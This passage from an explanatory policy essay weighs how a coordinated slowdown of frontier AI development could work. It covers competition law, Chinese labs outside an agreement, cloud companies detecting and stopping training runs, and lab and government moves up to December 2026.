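Competition law still leaves the labs several ways to coordinate. They could probably agree to test every model for the same dangers, but not to delay larger models until 2028, because a shared safety standard is much easier to defend than a shared limit on output. They can also lobby together for a law, and if Congress limited the pace of development, they would need no agreement among themselves. Congress can also permit cooperation that would otherwise be illegal. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the government used the Defense Production Act to let suppliers of medical equipment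 coordinate their deliveries. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private pact but a minor one for a government that wants a limit, and Trump had promised not to impose a limit.

### A lab outside the agreement

An agreement among American labs would not bind Chinese ones. In late November the gap between them was up to nine months by one estimate. Suppose that it is nine months and that the American labs halve their pace. The time they can gain before being overtaken depends on what happens to the Chinese labs:

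| Chinese labs' pace, compared with before | Time until they catch up | Delay the American labs have gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 months | 9 months |
| Three-quarters | 36 months | 18 months |
| Half | Never | No limit |

If the Chinese labs keep up their old pace, the Americans can gain no more time than their existing lead, which is less than the year or two that Amodei wants. Even a moderate slowdown in China could give them that year or two. One reason to expect a slowdown is that Chinese labs learn partly from American models, so slower American progress gives them less to copy. Another is that the chip rule of November 2026 may leave them short of compute. Moonshot expects its releases to take twice as long, which would halve its pace if each still brings the usual improvement.

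Amodei's plan relies on this, because he wants export controls to continue during any slowdown. The same controls could make China less willing to accept a joint limit. China's leaders might suspect that the Americans want an agreement mainly to preserve their lead, and the table gives them reason to.

Trump has shown little interest in such an agreement. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal in early October, despite progress at his summit with Xi. The summit produced steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not show either government how fast the other's labs are moving.

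The outsider could also be American. A new company, or Microsoft, could hire researchers who disliked the limit and rent the chips that the other labs had stopped using. A law that covered every developer above a certain size would deal with this much better than the accord, which binds only its signatories.

### Could cloud companies enforce a limit?

Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a government would have few suppliers to watch. Lennart Heim and colleagues suggested in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could keep records of their largest customers, check what those customers tell regulators, and in some cases cut off violators.

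A cloud company could detect a forbidden training run without reading the customer's data. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips exchange results constantly and draw power at the same moments for weeks. Chips that serve users work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with the time of day. The company could then compare the run's size with the limit and switch it off.

The method has gaps. Google, Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX, run their own data centers and would be policing themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic use several suppliers, so each supplier sees only part of their work, and Anthropic plans to lease more equipment that it controls directly. The suppliers could pool their records, but they would have to show each other what their best customers are doing. Recursive self-improvement is even harder to detect from outside the lab. Thousands of agents writing code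 for the next model look much like those writing code for paying customers, though evaluators embedded in the lab could tell them apart.

A limit on compute also would not stop labs from improving their methods. According to the earlier estimates, labs would progress at roughly half their former pace if training compute stopped growing. The table above is based on that slowdown, though automated research could make methods improve faster.

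It is less clear that cloud companies would want the job. A supplier that reported its customers could lose them to one that did not. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, which gain value as the company grows. Yet a limit on training might cost suppliers less than expected. Anthropic must pay its minimum commitments whether or not it trains models, and during a shortage other customers would rent any chips it stopped using. The payments that make slowing down expensive for a lab also protect its supplier, at least until the contracts end or the lab runs out of money.

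Microsoft and Amazon might even gain, because their own labs are behind and would have time to catch up. The main danger of letting cloud companies stop a rival's training run on safety grounds is therefore that they could use a doubtful case to help their own models. Suppliers that jointly refused to serve a lab without a legal duty to do so could also face an antitrust case for a boycott. A government would have to set the limit and hear appeals, and the suppliers would only measure and carry out orders.

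The November chip rule in the United States already relies on data centers in a similar way, by restricting exports to those that supply too much computing to Chinese companies. American suppliers have no comparable duty toward American labs.

### Developments up to December 2026

Anthropic has begun work with embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei published an outline for a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development more generally. He said Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily, but he still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He conceded that a safety-minded lab has more influence on others when it leads, but that leading speeds up the field.

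By early December, Congress had not passed a limit on the pace of AI development, and the labs had not announced a joint one. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, the day after Pichai signed the accord, and two stronger models within the next two months. Argon's training must have begun well before the accord, so its release doesn't show whether Google has since slowed down. The first models that labs planned after September will be better evidence, especially if the embedded evaluators publish how long training paused for safety work on each one.
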